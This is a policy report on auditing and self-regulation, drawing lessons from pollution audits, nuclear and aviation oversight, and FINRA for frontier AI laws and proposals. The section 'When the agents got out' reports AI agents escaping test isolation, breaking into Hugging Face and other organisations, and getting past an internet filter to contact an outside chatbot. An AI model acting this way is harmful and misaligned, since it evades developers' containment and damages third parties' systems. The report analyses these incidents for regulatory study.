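About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors than in the comparison group. For one common measure of water pollution, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit was 30, and plants that discharged their waste water directly averaged 191, so a plant could improve a great deal and still break the law. This helps explain why the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The reductions came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report. Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and the change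 in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Limiting the influence of the highest 1 percent of readings shrinks the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations.

The sample was too small to test each change separately. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped, but everyone in the treatment group got it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant can bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeats the measurements, and an auditor who depends on plants for future work still gains from a reputation for leniency.

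The board's own power to penalize plants was also essential. In the year before the trial, about a tenth of the plants had lost their water or electricity at least once as a penalty, so a bad report could be very expensive.

But the state adopted the reforms slowly and only in part. The board's leaders approved them in 2012 but needed the court's permission, and random assignment and fixed fees began only in January 2015. Officials had still not introduced the on-site re-checks by 2019, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The reasons may have included a lack of money or staff and the influence of existing auditors. Two other states considered the system but kept letting plants certify their own compliance.

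In August 2025 the national government adopted part of it. Audit rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment of auditors to projects. But they also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's tasks, and they leave fees to later guidelines. If those guidelines let companies choose or pay their auditors directly, much of the original problem will return.

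Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, and borrowers pay the agencies that rate their debt. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed such auditors' incentives. Anyone drafting an AI audit law also has to decide who should pick and pay the auditor.

### Two industries that policed themselves

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. Members reported on their own progress, and the association had no explicit penalties for those that fell behind.

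In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme using the toxic releases that about 3,600 chemical facilities had reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. King and Lenox concluded that without penalties, an industry code attracts firms that want a better reputation but don't want to make the improvements it calls for.

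Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later reached a similar conclusion about pollution, but estimated that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about 69 percent. Both results could be true, because an explosion destroys the firm's own equipment and may kill its staff, while neighbours suffer most of the harm from routine pollution. A voluntary code may help firms do what is already in their interest but do little about harm to others.

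After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs a nuclear power station in the country belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes staff from rival companies spends weeks at each plant, watches people work, and grades it from 1 to 5.

INPO can't fine anyone or close a plant. It relies partly on embarrassment. Each year it gathered the companies' chief executives and showed them how their plants compared. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in the early 1990s, called his book *Hostages of Each Other* because the executives believed that another serious accident anywhere could end the whole industry. Federal law also requires every operator to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, with a maximum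 of more than $100 million per reactor. The industry's mutual insurer adds a more regular incentive by using INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can shut down a nuclear plant, a power that the industry's own oversight body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), lacks. INPO's peer pressure worked much better at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after the NRC used that power. INPO had criticized the plant for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut it after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company running the plant a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left.

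Emergency shutdowns at a typical American reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because every operator joined it, leaving no comparison group, and the NRC was tightening its rules at the same time. The case for INPO therefore rests on how well its incentives work together rather than on a measured effect.

It has also failed seriously. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but then let it run until February. The agency's inspector general concluded that the NRC had made that decision largely to spare the company expense. This case comes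 closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture than most of the banking cases do.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve every new airliner design, but it has never had enough engineers to check each part itself, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than any outsider could, but the company whose work they approve also pays their salaries.

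Boeing designed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus model. The MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. When the sensor in use failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

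Boeing had a strong financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change. Airlines wanted pilots to be able to switch from the older 737 without simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed that training. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual did not know this.

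Investigators for a House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a similar failure in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency, and no rule clearly required them to. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure.

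The FAA was also poorly placed to notice. Its Boeing office had about 45 staff to oversee some 1,500 company employees in the approval unit. The agency had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans early on, and 79 of 91 by late 2016. A review by aviation authorities from several countries found that nobody had given the FAA an assessment of MCAS as a complete system. The agency's engineers saw only parts of it, like a bank examiner who finds each loan file sound but never sees the bank's total lending.

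The official inquiries disagreed about delegation. The House committee called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient". An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was basically sound and should be improved rather than replaced. The safety record gives that conclusion some support. The FAA had delegated work for decades, and from March 2009 to the end of 2018 only one passenger died in an accident on a scheduled US airline. Delegation seems to have worked well for familiar technology, where an experienced official was likely to notice a mistake. MCAS, however, was new to the 737, and the people who understood it worked for Boeing.

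Congress changed the rules for certifying aircraft in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf, and managers who pressure them face penalties. Manufacturers have to disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA can't delegate certification of a new critical feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. The agency had already taken back responsibility for issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX.

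These changes did not remove the conflict of interest. In February 2024 a group of experts found that Boeing's reorganization had made retaliation harder, but that managers could still influence the pay of employees in the approval unit and their ranking for layoffs. A month earlier, a panel had blown off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without four bolts. This was a failure in manufacturing, an area that the reforms of design approval had barely addressed. Nobody died, and the FAA capped production of the aircraft. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of the final certificates, in alternate weeks.

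### From frequent injuries to rare disasters

Across these industries, oversight worked best when checkers' income did not depend on what they found and the firm could lose a lot from a bad report. Responsible Care lacked both conditions. Checkers also had to reach the most dangerous places, which the extra visits in Gujarat mostly missed.

The strongest evidence for these conditions concerns frequent harms. Hundreds of factories have enough injuries in a few years for a trial to detect a 9 percent change. Serious reactor accidents, like banking crises, are too rare to study that way.

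Frequent harms can also be a misleading guide to rare ones. Before an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, the company had been reassured by the site's low rate of personal injuries. Federal investigators found that this rate had hidden the poor state of the equipment and procedures that kept fuel contained. A manager can do well at preventing falls and cuts while neglecting the work that prevents explosions. Judging Responsible Care by its effect on pollution would lead to the opposite error, because it seems to have prevented accidents without reducing pollution.

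Regulators can partly make up for the rarity of disasters by studying near misses. The NRC estimates how likely each serious fault at a reactor was to lead to core damage, and pays special attention to those with a chance of one in a million or more. It put the figure for Davis-Besse at about 6 in 1,000. These estimates give regulators something to measure between disasters, but they cover only faults that someone has found, and the hole at Davis-Besse had been growing for years before anyone found it.

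## Have the first AI rules changed what developers do?

The first AI laws have given officials more information about frontier AI developers. It is much harder to tell whether they have changed how these companies train or release models, partly because most of the laws are less than a year old or have not yet taken effect. The clearest changes in behaviour in 2026 came after the companies' own AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into other organizations' computers.

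### What binds developers in December 2026

The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. All these companies must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). If a model may pose systemic risk, its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and tampering. These duties began in 2025, a year before the Commission could investigate or fine anyone (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing and order a company to reduce a risk (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*,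 2026).

A company can show that it complies by following a code of practice. Most leading Western developers signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Companies that don't follow the code have to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. They must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use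 internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act follow a similar pattern and take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have expertise in frontier models and no financial conflicts, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted report. But the company still hires the auditor, as in Gujarat, where that arrangement produced many false reports.

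| Law | Status | Who it covers | Main duties | Who checks | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
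| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Publish safety information, report incidents | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois act | From January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Large frontier developers (revenue above $500 million) | Similar duties, plus a yearly audit | Independent auditor and state attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

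In September 2026 California also passed two laws about auditing. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. These laws could make audits more trustworthy, but they mostly govern how auditors work, whereas Illinois requires the largest developers to have an audit every year.

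Congress has not yet passed a comparable federal law. The most developed proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require incident reports and independent audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that one of its sponsors is rewriting the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws.

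The maximum penalty is much larger in the EU than in California. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in revenue would lose $100 million by delaying a release to finish a safety test. A $1 million penalty in California wouldn't justify the delay financially, even if the company were certain to pay it. The EU maximum would be $1.5 billion, so a 7 percent chance of paying it would cost more, on average, than the delay. However, the Commission could impose far less than the maximum, and California could find several violations at once. An analysis by the California Assembly shows that legislators cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million before they passed it, though even $10 million would have been too small to justify the delay in this example.

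### What companies already did without a law

Large AI developers were publishing safety frameworks before any law required it, as SB 53 acknowledges, so the existence of a framework isn't evidence that the law worked. Better evidence would be that the frameworks improve and that companies follow them. Two studies from 2025 show there was considerable room for improvement.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani used a detailed scoring scheme to grade 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023 that the companies had made. They gave credit only for what each company had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was little more than 50 percent. The average for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, was only 17 percent. Some companies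 may guard their weights carefully without disclosing it, but outsiders can't tell those companies from careless ones.

The second study, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. The criteria, such as whether a company says how much risk it will accept, were based on risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best practice from every framework would have reached 52 percent.

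These scores rate written frameworks, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. But the scores matter for SB 53 because the law requires a company to follow its own framework without setting a minimum for how strict it must be, so a company with a vague framework has little to comply with.

Both studies came out before SB 53 took effect, so they are a useful baseline. If someone repeats them and finds higher scores, the law won't necessarily be the reason. It covers most of the leading American developers at once, which leaves no similar group outside the law for comparison. Developers just below the $500 million threshold might eventually provide one, but very few of them are likely to build frontier models.

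Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The EU has one early figure on compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in August the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor joined its informal talks. The duty to publish had begun a year earlier. Some of these companies may offer only older models, which have until August 2027 to comply, but it looks as if some companies did not comply with the duty while it was not enforced.

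### A pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were not good enough for the models it was building. It dropped that promise in the version of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

SB 53 was already in force, but it lets a company weaken its framework without penalty as long as it publishes the new version and justifies the change within 30 days. The law may even discourage ambitious promises, since a company can now be penalized for breaking its own framework but not for leaving a promise out of it. This is a reason to worry about the law's design, but it doesn't explain what Anthropic did.

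Competition is a more likely explanation, given the condition Anthropic attached. A developer that pauses alone loses customers and may not make the world much safer if its rivals continue. Cautious banks face the same problem in a boom, and a capital requirement partly solves it by applying to every bank. None of the American state laws sets a comparable minimum for AI safety.

### When the agents got out

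During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during faulty tests.

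*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, in The Indian Express, reports that both companies told the Commission before making the news public. They did so shortly before the Commission gained the power to fine them. This is probably the best example so far of the Act affecting what developers do, because the Act requires them to report serious incidents. But they were about to publish the news anyway, so the Act may have changed only whom they told first.

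The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, after an earlier approach that *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes as very cooperative. Requests about the hacks followed in the autumn. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission has asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

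On 4 December, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its sources were anonymous, and a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

If the case goes ahead, it may depend on the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this means the Act does not cover testing. But Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of their models, and Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the hacks as a failure to meet this requirement. The exemption would also be harder to claim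 for any model that was already on sale when the company tested it.

If the lawyers are right, any developer could keep its most capable model in-house for months, use it to write code and run experiments, and avoid most of the Act's safety duties for that model until its release. A bank examiner with the same limits could review a loan only after the bank had sold it.

California's law has almost the opposite weakness. It clearly covers internal use, and a framework must address the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight. But its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. If an agent escaped from a test and did $200 million of damage to another company without injuring anyone, the developer would probably have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that made a catastrophe materially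 more likely. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control require death or injury. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Assembly's analysis shows that legislators deliberately limited some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm. As a result, developers don't have to report many near misses, which nuclear regulators use to judge the risk of rare disasters.

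The Commission also has to check what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, three European policy groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and call for the EU to build the capacity to verify them. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, one of the groups, Pour Demain, has separately judged the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

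### Who made the companies stop?

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack by pausing part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in August. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Half a year earlier, it had dropped its pledge to pause, so a company may still stop when something goes badly wrong, even without a formal promise.

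The companies lost time in a very competitive market by pausing, and no published safety framework had produced anything as visible that year. But the companies decided for themselves what to pause and when to resume. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, another OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, so whatever OpenAI had fixed in August was evidently not enough. OpenAI then announced a broader pause for its most capable models.

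We can't credit the law with these decisions. The Commission had not opened formal proceedings, and the incidents gave both companies strong reasons to act anyway, since a developer that can't contain its agents may lose customers, face lawsuits and damage its systems. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, seems to have prevented accidents because companies had similarly strong reasons to avoid them. The threat of regulation could still have contributed, since the Commission's power to fine developers began less than three weeks before OpenAI announced its first pause. We can't separate the effect of that threat from the effect of the hack.

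In 2026, direct government intervention led to a temporary restriction of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. An intervention like this can affect a model much faster than a fine, which may come years after the violation. Its effects are also easier to attribute, because the restriction applies to a named model for a limited time. But other developers remain free to release similar models, and when the restriction ends, the company is not required to work differently on its next model.

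The FRONTIER Act would give this kind of intervention a standing legal basis. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover models still in testing, while it is unclear whether the EU's powers do. Its use would depend heavily on the judgement of one political appointee, who would have to act before the harm was obvious, which Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors failed to do.

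### The White House accord

In late September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety, and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" in the industry.

The accord is voluntary, so a company can't be fined for ignoring it, and a court can't order the company to let an auditor in. The state laws are weaker than the EU's, but an attorney general can sue under them. SB 53 might still give the accord some indirect force, because it bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that falsely claimed to have passed an outside safety audit could therefore be liable in California.

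Public promises can also influence companies because breaking them is embarrassing, though among nuclear operators this worked best when a regulator could shut down a plant. The scores for the White House commitments of 2023 suggest that, without such a regulator, some companies will do most of what they promised and others will do very little.

### Reaching AI through the banks

Financial regulators have little direct authority over AI developers, but they can influence the banks that use AI or might suffer from it. On 7 April 2026 the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met the heads of five of the largest American banks to warn them about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had decided not to release publicly because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* points out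 that the meeting produced no rules and no written record, so the banks left without knowing what the officials expected them to do. In a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues worry that many banks will rely on the same few models and therefore make the same trades at the same moment, which could set off a fire sale. They want regulators to adjust capital and liquidity requirements for faster deposit runs and more frequent cyberattacks. These changes would help banks survive a failure of AI, but would give developers little reason to prevent one. They also suggest that AI providers should have "skin in the game", a financial stake in the outcome. This would give developers a stronger reason to prevent failures, but it would first require clear law on who is responsible when an AI system causes harm.

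## Should AI have a self-regulatory body like the one for brokers?

The companies that signed the White House accord promised to police themselves, but no regulator can make them do it. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) would go further, because its rules bind every firm in the industry and a government agency has to approve them. Most of the 2026 proposals for an AI version copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA has a mixed record on protecting customers, and there is almost no evidence about its effect on systemic risk.

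### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation. According to Gruver's *FDR’s lesson for AI regulation* (2026), it was formed in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated the exchange's members. A brokerage firm must join FINRA to trade securities for customers, and its brokers must register. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and about 630,000 registered brokers.

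FINRA, the self-regulatory body for brokers, drafts rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has the final say, as Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. A minor rule change takes effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A larger one first needs public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months. FINRA's staff examine firms and investigate complaints, and can seek fines, compensation for customers, suspensions and lifetime bans. A broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. Industry fees fund FINRA, whose budget of $1.3 billion is almost as large as the SEC's.

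The board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas's later article, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). Even if all 10 industry governors vote together, they need the votes of two public governors to win.

FINRA enforces both rules that brokers helped write and laws that Congress passed. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that FINRA works only because it rests on nearly a century of securities law. An AI body would have very little federal law to build on.

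### Brokers who break the rules

FINRA runs a free public database, BrokerCheck, that lists brokers' past jobs, customer complaints and penalties. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used it to follow about 1.2 million American financial advisers between 2005 and 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of offenders lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year. So out of every 100 advisers caught, roughly 70 were still working as advisers a year later.

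Some firms seemed to specialize in hiring advisers with records of misconduct. Misconduct was more common in counties with many elderly or less educated people, who may be less likely to look up an adviser's record. A public database does little to drive offenders out if their customers don't use it.

These figures don't show how much misconduct FINRA prevents, because every broker has to join, so there is no similar group outside it for comparison. A change in the regulation of investment advisers gives better evidence that oversight matters. The Dodd-Frank Act moved mid-sized advisers from the SEC to state regulators. Ben Charoenwong, Alan Kwan and Tarik Umar found that client complaints against them then rose by 30 to 40 percent relative to advisers who stayed with the SEC. The rise was larger in states whose regulators had fewer resources.

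FINRA also runs the arbitration system that settles most disputes between brokers and customers. It draws up a random list of arbitrators, and each side strikes out names and ranks the rest. Large firms have an advantage because they go through this many times and learn which arbitrators favour the industry, while most customers do it once. Egan, Matvos and Seru studied about 9,000 cases and found that industry-friendly arbitrators were 40 percent more likely to be selected than customer-friendly ones.

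Brokers could use the same system to have complaints erased from BrokerCheck. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob found that arbitrators approved most of these requests, and that brokers whose requests were granted were more than three times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. Many of the erased complaints had evidently been useful warnings. In 2023 FINRA tightened the process, and randomly selected panels of specially trained arbitrators now decide many requests.

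### Two scandals at FINRA's predecessor

In the early 1990s, Nasdaq dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. William Christie and Paul Schultz reported in 1994 that for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, dealers almost never used the odd eighths, so the gap between their buying and selling prices rarely fell below 25 cents. At that gap, a customer who bought 1,000 shares and then sold them paid the dealers $250, compared with $125 at a gap of one eighth.

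The NASD was supposed to police these dealers, but they had a lot of influence over it. Economists outside the industry noticed the pattern, and the dealers dropped the practice for several large companies' shares almost as soon as newspapers reported it. The Justice Department and the SEC then investigated. According to Thomas, the scandal led the SEC to require more varied boards, with seats reserved for the public.

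Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm belonged to the NASD, and he had served on its board. Examiners visited the firm regularly, but he ran his fraud through an investment advisory business that FINRA later said was outside its authority. A committee of FINRA's board concluded in 2009 that examiners had come across facts that, in hindsight, they should have pursued.

The failure to catch Madoff can't be blamed entirely on self-regulation, because the SEC did worse. It had authority over his advisory business and received six substantial complaints from 1992 onwards, but it never checked with an independent source whether his trades had taken place. The gap in FINRA's authority is still a useful warning for AI. A body that could examine only released models would have had no authority over OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

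### What brokers can't tell us about systemic risk

Thomas lists systemic risk among the subjects of FINRA's rules, but the research on FINRA's record measures harm to customers. If a broker sells a retired teacher an unsuitable fund, FINRA can order the broker to pay her back. Nobody could compensate the public in the same way after a banking crisis or an engineered epidemic.

The 2008 crisis was not a fair test of FINRA either. The big investment banks' brokerage units were members, but much of the danger came from borrowing by the wider groups, whose parent companies the SEC supervised under a voluntary programme. By late September 2008, Lehman Brothers had failed, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had agreed to be taken over, and the other two firms in the programme had become bank holding companies. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, closed the programme and said the crisis had made it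 clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". His remark applies better to the White House accord, which is voluntary, than to FINRA, where membership is compulsory.

### The proposals of 2026

Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, made his first proposal in April. Congress would put a new agency in charge of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that already included every major American developer except xAI. Membership would become compulsory. He argued that this would end the competition that had led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, because a company that spent longer on testing would no longer lose customers to one that didn't.

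In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, with both independent and industry directors, overseen by a federal agency. Until technical standards exist, companies would hire auditors every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. The auditors would work from a predefined set of documents. Companies could respond to the findings before the report was final, and the final report would go only to the FARO. Walker's announcement of the plan, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026), called the audits "voluntary".

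These audits have much the same weakness as the ones in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their auditors. An auditor who sees only a standard set of documents will also struggle to find a problem the company left out of them. Google presents the arrangement as a first step towards audits of the models themselves, which would be harder to pass with paperwork.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own plan on 14 July. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous skills in hacking and biology and for the ability to deceive. Developers could choose whether to take part at first, but would later have to do so to sell the model in the United States, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026).

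Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, for a body that would answer to the SEC. AI companies had complained about the government's improvised restrictions on new models that June. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which carried the report, noted that nobody yet knew what the body would test, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do. The SEC knows how to oversee SROs but has little experience judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

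Officials showed the plan to President Trump and the leading companies in mid-August. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told the president that he opposed it, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call*. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks preferred voluntary labels like the film industry's age ratings, as Zhang reports in the Chinese-language *Zuckerberg Privately Called Trump*. Sacks said the film industry's system had prevented more intrusive government intervention. That gives companies a reason to like voluntary labels, but it isn't evidence that labels would make AI safer. In early September, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that neither option would put the government in charge.

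The administration chose neither that month, and the accord followed. Its signatories agreed to hire outside auditors and have an independent board committee review their reports, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The White House has since set a 31 December deadline for hiring the auditors. The committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027, the Czech news site iDNES.cz reports.

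The debate in Congress has moved away from a FINRA-style body. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a government regulator in the Commerce Department. Democrats won both houses in November, but AP notes that Trump has resisted anything that could slow the industry. A deadlock could bring the FINRA idea back as a compromise, because it would let companies help write the rules.

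### Thomas's design

Thomas's July 2026 article contains the most detailed plan. Its "supervisor" is a government agency that he would build around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office.

| Part | What Thomas proposes | Weakness it is meant to cure |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory above 10²⁶ training operations; the supervisor updates the threshold | Careless firms undercut careful ones; existing members set the boundary to suit themselves |
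| Board | Two or three more independent governors than industry ones; industry seats filled by election; terms of more than four years | One firm or the whole industry takes control; politicians replace governors they dislike |
| New rules | The supervisor can demand a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the response is inadequate | Members write the minimum and then stop |
| Enforcement | Staff audit training, testing and internal use; the supervisor can enforce the rules itself and penalize the SRO | Members go easy on each other |
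| Staff | Pay of about $1 million a year for AI engineers | Government salaries are too low to attract experts |
| Money | A charge on companies that provide computing power, within limits set by law | The body depends on a few members, or on Congress |

The power to impose rules is probably the best part of Thomas's proposal. The regulator of the American electricity grid can order its SRO to propose a standard, but has to accept a weak one. The SEC can add to or delete FINRA's rules. Thomas would give the SRO a deadline and let the regulator act if the SRO misses it, so members couldn't protect themselves by doing nothing.

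The charge on computing would be affordable, since a staff of 300 engineers would cost $300 million a year, or 0.1 percent of $300 billion in computing spending. But the charge would make the body less independent of its members than it seems, because Google both develops frontier models and sells computing power. Microsoft and Amazon also sell computing power and have invested heavily in AI developers.

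Thomas's method for choosing independent governors is a bigger problem. A candidate would need the support of a majority of both the industry governors and the independent ones. Thomas wants people whom the industry respects, but this rule would let developers reject anyone they expected to be tough. The supervisor could veto a candidate but not appoint one, so a seat might stay empty until the industry governors accepted someone.

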